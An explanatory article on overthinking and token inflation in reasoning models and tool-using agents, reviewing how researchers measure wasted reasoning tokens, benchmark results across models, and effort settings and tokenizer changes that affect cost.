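# Overthinking and token inflation in reasoning models and tool-using agents

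## What do overthinking and token inflation mean?

A language model overthinks when it keeps writing out its reasoning after further reasoning has stopped improving its expected answer. The usual example is the question "what is 2 plus 3?". *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) found that early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as ordinary language models did to reach the same answer, 5. Token inflation is a broader term for growth in the tokens a model uses per task without a matching gain in results. It covers needless actions as well as needless reasoning.

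### Tokens and what they cost

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text the model generates) than for input (the text it receives). Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

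A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, tries approaches and checks results, and then writes its answer. The chain is usually much longer than the answer. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. Customers mostly do not see the reasoning tokens. OpenAI hides those of its models, bills them at the output rate, and says a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If a customer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it before finishing its chain of thought, and the customer then pays for the reasoning but receives no answer.

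*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows the usage record of one such request, which lists 2,624 reasoning tokens.

The request in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* produced hidden text that nobody reads, which would cost between six and seven cents at Opus 4.7's output price. A service that handled a million such requests a day would pay about $66,000 a day for the hidden text.

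### Where the long chains come from

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. In this form of training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the score each attempt receives. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several complete answers, each with its own chain of thought, and a program rewards those whose final result matches the known solution. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final result is correct. The training algorithm then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less probable.

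The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reports that this kind of training brings out long chains of reasoning and self-checking. Another survey, *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du et al., 2025), describes the reward used to train DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese reasoning model, and its imitators as based on accuracy and correct format. Length isn't scored, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 300 tokens as after 9,000.

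### Agents and effort settings

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. When a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model reasons about the request and writes a tool call, such as a command that searches the code for a function. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reasons again and writes the next call, and this repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

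Agents can waste tokens in their reasoning between tool calls and in the calls themselves. The reasoning can run on too long. Hu and colleagues, for example, describe agents that make ever more elaborate plans without carrying any of them out. Calls can also be redundant. A call is redundant if deleting it or merging it with another would lose nothing the answer depends on, as when an agent opens the same unchanged file twice. Each call's output also stays in the trajectory, where the model reads it again at later steps and the customer pays for it again as input, though often at a discount.

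Providers now give users some control over this through effort settings. OpenAI's range from "none" to "max", though the available levels depend on the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". The level affects explanations and tool calls as well as reasoning, so Claude also makes fewer and terser calls at lower levels. At "low", according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model still reasons about a hard enough problem at low effort, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic warns that for Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model, "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain.

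### Long chains and wasteful chains

Length alone does not show that a model has overthought. Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models 500 competition mathematics problems and counted the separate solutions in each response, where a solution is a stretch of text that contains an answer. One of the models, QwQ-32B-Preview, averaged 3.7 solutions per response on the easier problems and 3.0 on the hardest, even though the number of tokens rose steadily with difficulty. The hardest problems thus produced the longest responses but the fewest repeated solutions, and much of the length of those responses came from the difficulty of the problems.

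Even a single test can mix necessary and unnecessary reasoning. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) ran a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on grade-school word problems with its reasoning mode off and then on. Accuracy rose from 75 to 92 percent, and the average response grew from 118 words to 1,022. But the model had already solved three quarters of the problems without reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of the extra computation brought no measurable gain. Nobody knew beforehand which problems the model would get wrong without reasoning.

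Yue and colleagues define overthinking as a tendency to produce "unnecessarily long, redundant, or overly complex" reasoning. This definition leaves open what the reasoning has to be necessary for. Researchers have given at least three answers, and the amount of waste they find depends heavily on which one they choose.

### Tokens after the first correct answer

Chen and colleagues count every token after a response first states the correct answer as waste. They measure efficiency by dividing the tokens up to that point by the tokens in the whole response, scoring a response zero if it never gives the correct answer, and then average over all questions. One response to "what is 2 plus 3?" used 901 tokens and contained 13 solutions. The first solution took 39 tokens, so the response was 4.3 percent efficient.

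The measure is easy to apply to a finished chain, but it relies on a correctness label, which the model does not have while generating the chain. After the model writes an answer, checking might reveal whether it is correct or only plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that in the chains of Qwen3-235B-A22B that contained several different answers, the correct one could appear almost anywhere in the sequence, so stopping at the first correct answer would have required a way to identify it.

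The measure also treats tokens spent confirming the result by a second method as inefficient. Chen and colleagues' companion measure counts the tokens of every solution that takes a new approach as efficient, whether or not the solution is right. By that measure, the same 901-token response is 35.8 percent efficient, about eight times the earlier figure. The lower figure is surely fairer for 2 plus 3, where some of the new approaches converted the sum into binary and Roman numerals, but for a difficult proof an independent check may justify the extra tokens.

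Extra reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, but counting surplus tokens doesn't show whether they did harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore starts from the minimum reasoning a question requires and tracks how correctness changes as the model reasons further.

### Tokens above the shortest correct answer

Another approach compares a response with the shortest correct one that the same model can produce. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview answer each problem in a set of mathematics problems ten times and discarded the wrong answers. The shortest correct response to each problem averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest averaged 2,259. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, its responses averaged 1,435 tokens, about 36 percent above the shortest. The model can therefore already produce shorter correct solutions, which is useful evidence for anyone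 who wants to train a model to be brief.

Waste measured against the shortest correct response depends on how many responses are sampled, however. A hundred samples would probably include a shorter correct response than ten would, so the measured waste would grow even though the model had not changed. The shortest response may also be correct by luck, most obviously on a multiple-choice question, where a guess is sometimes right. It can also contain waste itself. In Chen and colleagues' sample, about 30 percent of the tokens in even the shortest responses came after the first correct answer.

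Zhang and colleagues use a related baseline for models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. For questions the model answers correctly with reasoning off, they count the extra length with reasoning on as overthinking. This method doesn't require a search for the shortest sample, but it excludes questions the model can solve only by reasoning, where a chain can also be three times too long.

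### Tokens that do not raise the expected score

The remaining definition is based on the value of further reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tests token budgets from 500 to 16,000 and measures how much accuracy changes with each additional 500 tokens. A negative change indicates overthinking. From around 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and this happened sooner on easier problems. Zhang and colleagues use a similar definition. They divide the chain of reasoning into sub-thoughts, each containing an answer, and say overthinking starts when the gain per sub-thought falls below a threshold.

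This comes closest to what a user would want to know, because it allows for checking that pays and for long chains on hard problems. It has weaknesses of its own:

- The threshold is a choice. On a set of date-arithmetic questions, Zhang and colleagues place the start of overthinking after the eighth sub-thought for two models. In one, the next sub-thought lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 62.1 percent. In the other it raised accuracy from 84.8 to 85.1 percent, and counts as overthinking only because they set that model's threshold at one point instead of zero.
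- The chains may be artificial. To reach a large budget, *When More Thinking Hurts* appends the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish early, so part of the harm it measures may come from reasoning that the model would not have written unprompted.
- Averages can mislead. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) argues that accuracy curves overstate the harm within a chain when they average only over the chains still running at each length. Those chains probably belong to harder questions, so accuracy would fall along the curve even if no individual chain got worse.

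*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures overthinking without forcing the model to reason for longer. It cuts a model's own chain at successive points, measures the accuracy of the answer at each, and marks the earliest point at which accuracy is highest. The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens after that point. Because the method selects the highest measured accuracy, the accuracy lost by continuing can never come out below zero, and random variation between measurements will tend to exaggerate it.

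All these measures are computed after the fact and require an answer key. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* points out that a model deciding whether to stop needs to estimate both how good its answer is now and how good it would be if the model continued. A chain whose current answer is wrong may still be very likely to end with the right one.

Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has confirmed the same answer twice in a row. The rule needs no answer key. On the date-arithmetic questions, it cut response length by about half for both models. Accuracy rose from 53 percent with the full chain to 62 percent for Qwen3-235B-A22B, but fell from 84 percent to 69 percent for Qwen3-32B, which evidently benefited from the repeated checks.

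### Other uses of "token inflation"

Some researchers use "token inflation" to mean a form of overcharging. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) applies it to a provider that raises the count of hidden tokens to enlarge the bill, and Sun and colleagues use "token count inflation" in the same sense. The provider can report more tokens than the model generated, or pad the hidden reasoning with filler that costs little to generate. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related practice, covertly lengthening the visible output, which it calls an attack. Its audit of 15 commercial services flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with this practice. These are all forms of dishonesty by the provider, whereas overthinking occurs even when the provider counts tokens honestly. A customer who sees only a total on the bill may be unable to tell the two apart.

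"Token inflation" also describes an increase in token count caused by a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a tokenizer that turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content, and left the price per token unchanged. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) measured 1.46 times as many tokens for the model's system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to it, and expected "this token inflation" to make the model around 40 percent more expensive to use. For a 30-page PDF, he measured only 1.08 times as many.

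Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 also reasons more than its predecessor at the higher effort levels, especially late in agent runs, and that this makes it more reliable on hard problems. Where the added reasoning improves results, it is not token inflation in the sense of growth without gain. Anthropic's coding evaluation showed better token usage at every effort level, but the company advises customers to measure the difference on their own traffic. A raw comparison of the two models' token counts would mix the effects of the extra reasoning and the new tokenizer. Running identical text through both tokenizers, as Willison did, isolates the tokenizer's effect, and the remaining difference can then be compared with any change in results.

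## How much do reasoning models overspend on easy problems?

Chen and colleagues made the first broad measurement in December 2024. They gave problems of three levels of difficulty to two reasoning models whose chains of thought anyone can read, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The easiest set, ASDIV, has 2,305 word problems from elementary school. GSM8K has 1,319 that a middle-school student should be able to solve, and MATH500 has 500 from high-school competitions. Chen and colleagues ran the same problems on ordinary language models, which write one solution and stop. Accuracy and average tokens per response came out as follows:

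| Test set | Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6%, 166 tokens | 96.9%, 742 tokens | 97.1%, 845 tokens |
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 220 tokens | 94.8%, 773 tokens | 96.4%, 1,056 tokens |
| MATH500 | 75.4%, 553 tokens | 93.0%, 2,408 tokens | 96.4%, 2,704 tokens |

On every problem set, the reasoning models wrote 3.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as Llama-3.3-70B. This ratio hardly changed with the accuracy gain, which was 18 to 21 points on the competition problems and less than two on the elementary ones. The twentyfold gap on "what is 2 plus 3?" is an extreme case, since the ratio on ordinary school problems was closer to four or five.

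Chen and colleagues' measure of outcome efficiency estimates how much of this length was surplus:

efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × (T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to question i, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The two models scored between 42 and 52 percent over whole test sets, compared with 4.3 percent for the response to 2 plus 3, so about half of what they wrote came after the first correct answer. In more than 92 percent of the responses that reached a correct answer, the first solution was correct.

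Stopping after the first solution would have closed only part of the gap with ordinary models. QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution to an ASDIV problem averaged 287 tokens, longer than Llama-3.3-70B's entire response.

DeepSeek-R1 also produced more solutions per response on easier problems, averaging 4.6 on the easier levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the harder ones. Its total tokens still rose with difficulty, as did QwQ-32B-Preview's. The second solution often checked the first by the same method. The third was more likely to try a new approach, and from the fourth onwards the models increasingly repeated earlier ones.

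To reduce overthinking, Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own output. They cut correct responses down to the first correct solution plus one more that confirmed it, and trained the model to prefer these to its longest responses. On MATH500, the average response fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, while accuracy went from 93.0 to 92.8 percent. They report a saving of 48.6 percent in their introduction, but the token counts in their results give 44.7 percent, and 48.6 percent is the saving on ASDIV. Keeping only the first correct solution saved more tokens but lowered accuracy to 91.0 percent. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, keeping two solutions cut tokens by almost half, and accuracy fell from 46.7 to 43.3 percent. That drop is one problem out of thirty, too few to show whether the shorter responses hurt accuracy.

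### Tests with deliberately easy questions

For each question in three demanding test sets, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, took a model's average response length and subtracted the length of the shortest correct response from any model in their pool. The average of these differences is the model's global overthinking score, which they interpret as the tokens it wastes per question. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 3,698, and its successor QwQ-32B scored 11,248. Seven of the eight ordinary models scored below 500.

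The successor was also right more often, 94 percent of the time against 80, so some of the tokens counted as waste probably helped. A second score, the gap between a model's own longest and shortest responses to the same question, is less easily explained this way. For QwQ-32B, this gap averaged 13,662 tokens.

Test sets built to challenge the best models contain few easy questions, so Pu and colleagues wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 questions that people answer without effort. It covers arithmetic, casual conversation, elementary programming and small language tasks such as paraphrasing. Models that used more tokens were no more accurate on arithmetic and did worse on the other three groups. The grading may account for some of this, because GPT-4o marked the conversation and language answers partly on conciseness. But models that used more tokens also did worse on programming, where answers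 were scored on test cases and length didn't matter. Still, this is a correlation across about a dozen models, and it could arise because some of the wordier ones were bad at these tasks.

Pu and colleagues' remedy, THOUGHTTERMINATOR, requires no retraining. It predicts a question's difficulty and sets a token deadline accordingly. At least every 250 tokens, it inserts a message stating how many tokens the model has used and how many remain, and at the deadline it forces an answer. This cut the global overthinking scores of five reasoning models by 76 to 91 percent. Accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). It fell from 94 to 80 percent for QwQ-32B, so at least some of the tokens counted as excess for that model had been useful.

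*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a wider survey. Its benchmark, LLMThinkBench, covers 53 models and 14 kinds of calculation, such as sorting a list, dividing two numbers or finding a median. A program generates fresh numbers, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The Overthinking Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy A and token efficiency E, 2AE / (A + E), where E runs from 1 for the lowest average token count in the study to 0 for the highest. Despite the score's name, higher is better.

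Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 0.863, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained further on long chains of thought, scored 0.352. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens per problem against Phi-4's 379, and was less accurate, at 72 percent against 79. When Srivastava and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, well above what Phi-4 needed, Phi-4-reasoning couldn't shorten its reasoning to fit, and its accuracy dropped to 53 percent.

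In their summary, Srivastava and colleagues say that reasoning models generate about 18 times as many tokens as ordinary models while sometimes losing accuracy. That figure comes from one pair of models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which averaged 6,781 tokens, and Phi-4, which averaged 379. In another pair, Qwen3-14B used 3,608 tokens per problem and reached 87 percent accuracy, while Qwen2.5-14B, an older ordinary model of the same size, used 260 tokens and reached 64 percent. The two Qwen models differ in more than their reasoning, but the extra tokens were probably not all wasted.

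Some of the "basic" problems are also fairly laborious. The lists have up to 64 numbers, and a multiplication can have eight factors, each as large as 1,000. Written working should help with these problems, but an average over all 14 tasks mixes them with simple comparisons of two numbers.

The benchmark's results for OpenAI's models are easier to interpret. o3 scored 97 percent at low, medium and high effort, but generated about 8 percent more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 scored 97 percent at both medium and high effort, but used more tokens at high effort. Both models had little accuracy left to gain on these problems, so the extra tokens were almost entirely wasted.

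A model could do well on a test of only easy questions by never reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of two results for each of its 33 models. One rewards answering simple queries correctly with little reasoning, and the other is accuracy on problems that need reasoning, so a model that reasons little on both kinds of problem gets a poor overall score.

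### What the surplus consists of

Zhang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, ran 14 open models on six sets of simple questions. Responses with reasoning were typically five to twenty times as long as responses without it. The study also varied the difficulty within a single type of question. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, turning the reasoning mode on had these effects:

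| Questions | Accuracy, off → on | Words per response, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems, grade 1 | 97.4% → 100% | 47 → 320 |
| Word problems, grade 5 | 76.0% → 90.4% | 127 → 702 |
| Date arithmetic, level 1 | 95.9% → 99.4% | 71 → 261 |
| Date arithmetic, level 2 | 95.5% → 97.6% | 114 → 680 |
| Date arithmetic, level 3 | 32.2% → 52.5% | 309 → 2,486 |
| Date arithmetic, level 5 | 8.7% → 45.4% | 324 → 3,336 |

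On first-grade problems and the two easiest levels of date arithmetic, the model wrote four to seven times as many words and gained two to four points in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, and that it is also wasted on problems beyond a model's capacity. The table supports the second claim less well than the first, because the largest gain in accuracy is in the bottom row, although the model still gets most of those questions wrong.

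Zhang and colleagues studied what the long chains contain. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the reasoning of four models into sub-thoughts and label the step from each one to the next. A step might verify the previous answer, correct it, try another approach, or backtrack to an earlier path. The researchers then drew each chain as a graph with one node for every distinct answer, and merged the graphs of similar questions. They found two patterns in chains with at least three distinct answers.

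In one pattern, called Late Landing, the early answers are nearly always wrong, the model corrects itself step by step, and the correct answer tends to come last. The waste comes at the end, where the model repeatedly confirms the same answer. Three of the four models, including Qwen3-32B, showed this pattern. In the other pattern, Explorer, the correct answer can appear at any point, and the model may find it early, then drop it and consider alternatives. Only Qwen3-235B-A22B showed this pattern, so it may be peculiar to that model.

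The difference affects when it is safe to stop a model. Zhang and colleagues' rule of stopping after two consecutive confirmations lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on level-3 date arithmetic by 15 points. Waiting for a third confirmation recovered 11 of those points and still reduced length by about 40 percent. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, they also ended the reasoning when the model backtracked and arrived at an answer it had given before. Accuracy was the same as with the simpler rule, and the reduction in length rose from about half to nearly 60 percent.

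Srivastava and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis after annotating about 5,000 responses by hand. They sorted most of the long ones into four types of waste: repeated verification, self-contradiction, irrelevant exploration, and failure to stop. Failure to stop made up less than 2 percent. On one division problem, Phi-4 needed 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 because it verified the result three times. About 11 percent of the long responses contained intermediate steps that helped. On a complicated sorting task, for example, Phi-4-reasoning wrote 3.5 times as much as Phi-4, and the annotators judged the extra length justified.

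### When the smaller model spends more

A small model usually costs less per token than a large one, but it can use so many more tokens that the advantage disappears. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, and its results now include models from spring 2026. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5 percent of the problems, while the 397-billion-parameter version averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5 percent.

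That is about 540,000 tokens per correct answer for the small model and 39,000 for the large one. The small model's correct answers would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than a fourteenth of the large model's.

Overthinking is only part of that factor of fourteen. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) show how to break such a gap into its causes. They measure efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 tokens, which depends on how often the model finishes within its token limit, how often its finished answers are correct, and how long its responses are on average. For the two Qwen models, response length contributes a factor of 4.4 and the difference in accuracy a factor of 3.1. In Kaiser and colleagues' own tests on a logic benchmark, many inefficient models gave more wrong answers without being especially wordy. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually answered correctly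 when it finished, but often ran out of tokens first.

OckBench also leaves out easy problems by design. Du and colleagues discarded every problem that their reference models solved more than 90 percent or less than 10 percent of the time. They then kept the remaining problems on which token counts varied most between models. This makes the benchmark good for telling models apart, but the gaps it finds are probably wider than those a user would see on everyday requests.

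More tokens don't always mean a larger bill. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at medium effort for almost the same accuracy, but its price per token was so much lower that its output for all 200 problems cost $4.70, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost more than either, at $12.60. OckBench's combined score doesn't include price. It is accuracy in percentage points minus 10 × ln(T/10,000 + 1), where T is the average number of tokens. This penalty is 22 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3 for GPT-5.4. Du and colleagues chose the size of the penalty partly because it ranks stronger models above weaker ones, so the ranking isn't independent evidence that stronger models reason more efficiently, and the raw token counts are better evidence.

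### Do the frontier models of late 2026 still do it?

Closed models already used fewer tokens than open ones in 2025. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* gave a range of open and closed models five questions with one-word answers. One asked for the capital of Australia. Every model answered correctly, but they used hundreds of tokens on average. Most open models used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. Newer versions of the closed models used fewer tokens than earlier ones, while newer versions of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models used more.

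The model that used the fewest tokens on these questions was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so being open does not itself make a model use more tokens. On a competition problem about apple trees, it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104. Its reasoning used clipped phrases and far fewer repeated checks, which suggests that OpenAI trained it to be brief.

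Developers have since described further savings. *Exstill* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while using 76 percent fewer output tokens. This compares two different models on substantial coding work, so it does not show how either behaves on easy questions.

Independent measurements broadly support this. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens with 84.5 percent accuracy, and Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 with 83.0 percent. Because Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, the amount of text probably fell by even more than the token counts did. Du and colleagues also compared token use on easier and harder problems. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini used more tokens as the problems got harder, while Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 on nearly every problem, including the easier ones.

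The most recent figures come from *TuringSpace* (November 2026), which tests models on 125 interactive spatial reasoning puzzles modelled on CAPTCHAs. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kimi K3, an open model, used 24,015 per attempt and solved 32 percent of the puzzles.

*TuringSpace* also compares how much each model reasoned on the hardest and easiest quarters of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra reasoned 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter, Claude Fable 5.1 twice as much, Gemini 4 Argon 1.9 times and Claude Opus 5.5 1.8 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reasoned almost equally long on both, with ratios of at most 1.07.

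*TuringSpace* takes the flat ratios as a sign that these weaker models spend much of their reasoning on puzzles that do not need it. That is plausible, but the easiest quarter of a difficult test may still be difficult for a weak model. Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6 percent at its lowest effort setting to 74.4 percent at its highest, so more reasoning often helped it on these puzzles. The evidence of waste is stronger for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose success rate stayed between 29.6 and 33.6 percent at every setting.

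The best models of late 2026 therefore seem to adjust their reasoning to the problem better than the models of 2024 did, though some cheaper and open models still do not. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its closest rivals on questions as simple as those in DUMB500, so it is unknown how many unnecessary tokens they still use on trivial requests.

Researchers also know much less about what closed models write in their reasoning chains. Nous Research compared the number of characters each service returned with the number of tokens it billed. Open models returned about three characters per token, as expected for full text. OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, which is consistent with a summary of the reasoning. Outsiders can still count the billed tokens and mark the answers, and Kaiser and colleagues designed their method to need nothing more. But counting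 repeated solutions, labelling sub-thoughts and applying the truncation method of *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* all require the chain itself. Nearly all the evidence about repeated checking and abandoned answers therefore comes from open models, and only OpenAI can see whether GPT-6 Astra still checks easy answers repeatedly.

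## What do the extra reasoning tokens buy?

A model cannot look up whether its first answer is right, so spending a few more tokens to check every answer may be worthwhile even if the check only occasionally catches an error. Researchers can test this by counting the answers that change when a model reasons for longer. If the model answers *N* questions, and longer reasoning corrects *c* wrong answers but replaces *a* of the right ones with wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (*c* − *a*) / *N*. Checking is worthwhile only if *c* is larger than *a* and the gain in accuracy justifies the extra tokens.

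### Answers corrected and answers abandoned

*When More Thinking Hurts* counted these changes, which it calls flips, for two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. Each model answered 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at 32 different token budgets. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Token budget | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
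|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

The first 1,500 extra tokens added 9.6 points, or 3.2 per 500 tokens. Going from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens added only 2.0 points, and the last 4,000 tokens subtracted 0.9.

According to the published flip counts, the model abandoned 0.32 right answers for each wrong one it corrected at a budget of 2,000 tokens, 1.09 at 7,000 and 7.55 at 16,000. On these figures, extra reasoning starts to do more harm than good at about 7,000 tokens. But the counts are inconsistent with the reported accuracies. A model that abandons more right answers than it corrects wrong ones between two budgets must lose accuracy, yet DeepSeek-R1-32B gained two points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* describes each count as a total over all the steps from that budget up to 16,000. Such totals cannot grow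 as the starting budget rises, but the number of abandoned answers grows from 31 to 83. The final drop in accuracy is also smaller than 1.7 points, the effect of a single problem. The evidence that accuracy levels off is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning becomes harmful at 7,000 tokens.

The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, are more coherent. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent with 16,000, a drop of about five questions. Abandoned answers began to outnumber corrected ones near the peak.

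Checking an answer can also introduce errors. The researchers read 80 cases in which the model had given up a right answer on AIME. In 54 of them, it explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, decided on a recheck that it might have overcounted the boundary cases, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a slip, and in the remaining 10, the text had become repetitive and unfocused.

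Rechecking would be more useful if models did it mainly where an error was likely. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an early guess triggers some of it instead. A model forms this guess as soon as it reads a question, before any systematic reasoning, and conflict between the guess and the later reasoning is a key cause of redundant steps.

To check whether forced continuation had caused the harm, *When More Thinking Hurts* examined 312 responses in which DeepSeek-R1-32B exceeded 8,000 tokens without being forced to continue, and found that accuracy fell similarly with length. But the longer responses came mostly from harder problems, so lower accuracy would be expected anyway. The lengths are also hard to reconcile with other measurements. The 312 came from 560 responses, 500 of them to MATH-500, which implies an average of more than 4,000 tokens on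 that set. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* measured an average of 3,142 there for what appears to be the same model.

### Probing chains that the model wrote itself

The same work, published in October 2026, avoids forced continuation. Its researchers took six open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters and had each write 16 chains of thought for each of 963 questions. They cut every chain about once per 256 tokens and, at each cut, had the model answer 16 times from what it had written so far. Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens up to cut k, P(k) the share of the 16 answers that were right, and n the end of the chain. The reference point k* is the earliest cut with the highest P(k). Two measures follow:

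Overthinking Ratio: OR = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy Degradation: AD = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose a chain of 8,000 tokens reaches its highest accuracy, 75 percent, after 2,000 tokens and ends at 69 percent. Its OR is 75 percent and its AD is 6 percentage points. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Test set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
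| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |

Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by between 25 points (on MATH-500) and 54 points (on AIME), but the later part of the chains helped much less. On MATH-500, the models wrote nearly four fifths of their tokens after accuracy peaked and lost less than two points, so most of the excess was harmless. On GPQA, they wrote a smaller share after the peak but lost about nine times as much accuracy. Across the 24 combinations of model and test set, a higher OR went with a slightly lower AD.

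Picking the highest of many noisy accuracy estimates probably accounts for part of the GPQA loss. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 60 percent at every one of 22 cuts, about the number in an average GPQA chain. With 16 answers per cut, each estimate has a standard error of 12 points, and the highest of the 22 would typically be more than 20 points above the true accuracy. The chain would show a large AD even though its true accuracy never changed. This affects questions that the model answers inconsistently, and GPQA probably has more of them than MATH-500, where the models end up right almost every time. The researchers' own check supports this explanation, since using only 4 answers per cut raises the overall AD from 9.03 to 11.07 points and the OR from 64.3 to 74.7 percent. Both would probably fall with more than 16 answers per cut.

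The changes from one cut to the next are a better, though imperfect, test of the insurance argument. Early in a chain, accuracy rose more often than it fell. Later, most steps left it unchanged, and falls became more common relative to rises, outnumbering them in places. Only long chains reach the later positions, so the later results lean towards harder questions. Still, the comparison suggests that late rechecking seldom changes the answer and, when it does, is not clearly more likely to help than to hurt.

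### Why no system can stop at the first correct answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* calculated the effect of stopping models when they find the right answer, the obvious remedy if they often find it and then lose it. The paper split each reasoning chain at its line breaks, added a sentence after each step that made the model answer at once, and recorded the first step after which it answered correctly. It called the remaining steps verbose overthinking if the chain's final answer was also right, and harmful overthinking if it was wrong.

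Stopping at the first correct answer improved the accuracy of all five image-reasoning models tested, on all six sets of visual questions. R1-VL, for example, would have gone from 52.8 to 68.5 percent on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Text-only models showed the same pattern. Qwen3 scored 55.8 percent on GPQA with full reasoning, but would have scored 77.9 percent if stopped at its first correct answer, using an average of 29 steps instead of 126. The 22.1-point gain is by definition the share of questions on which Qwen3 had the right answer at some step but finished with a wrong one.

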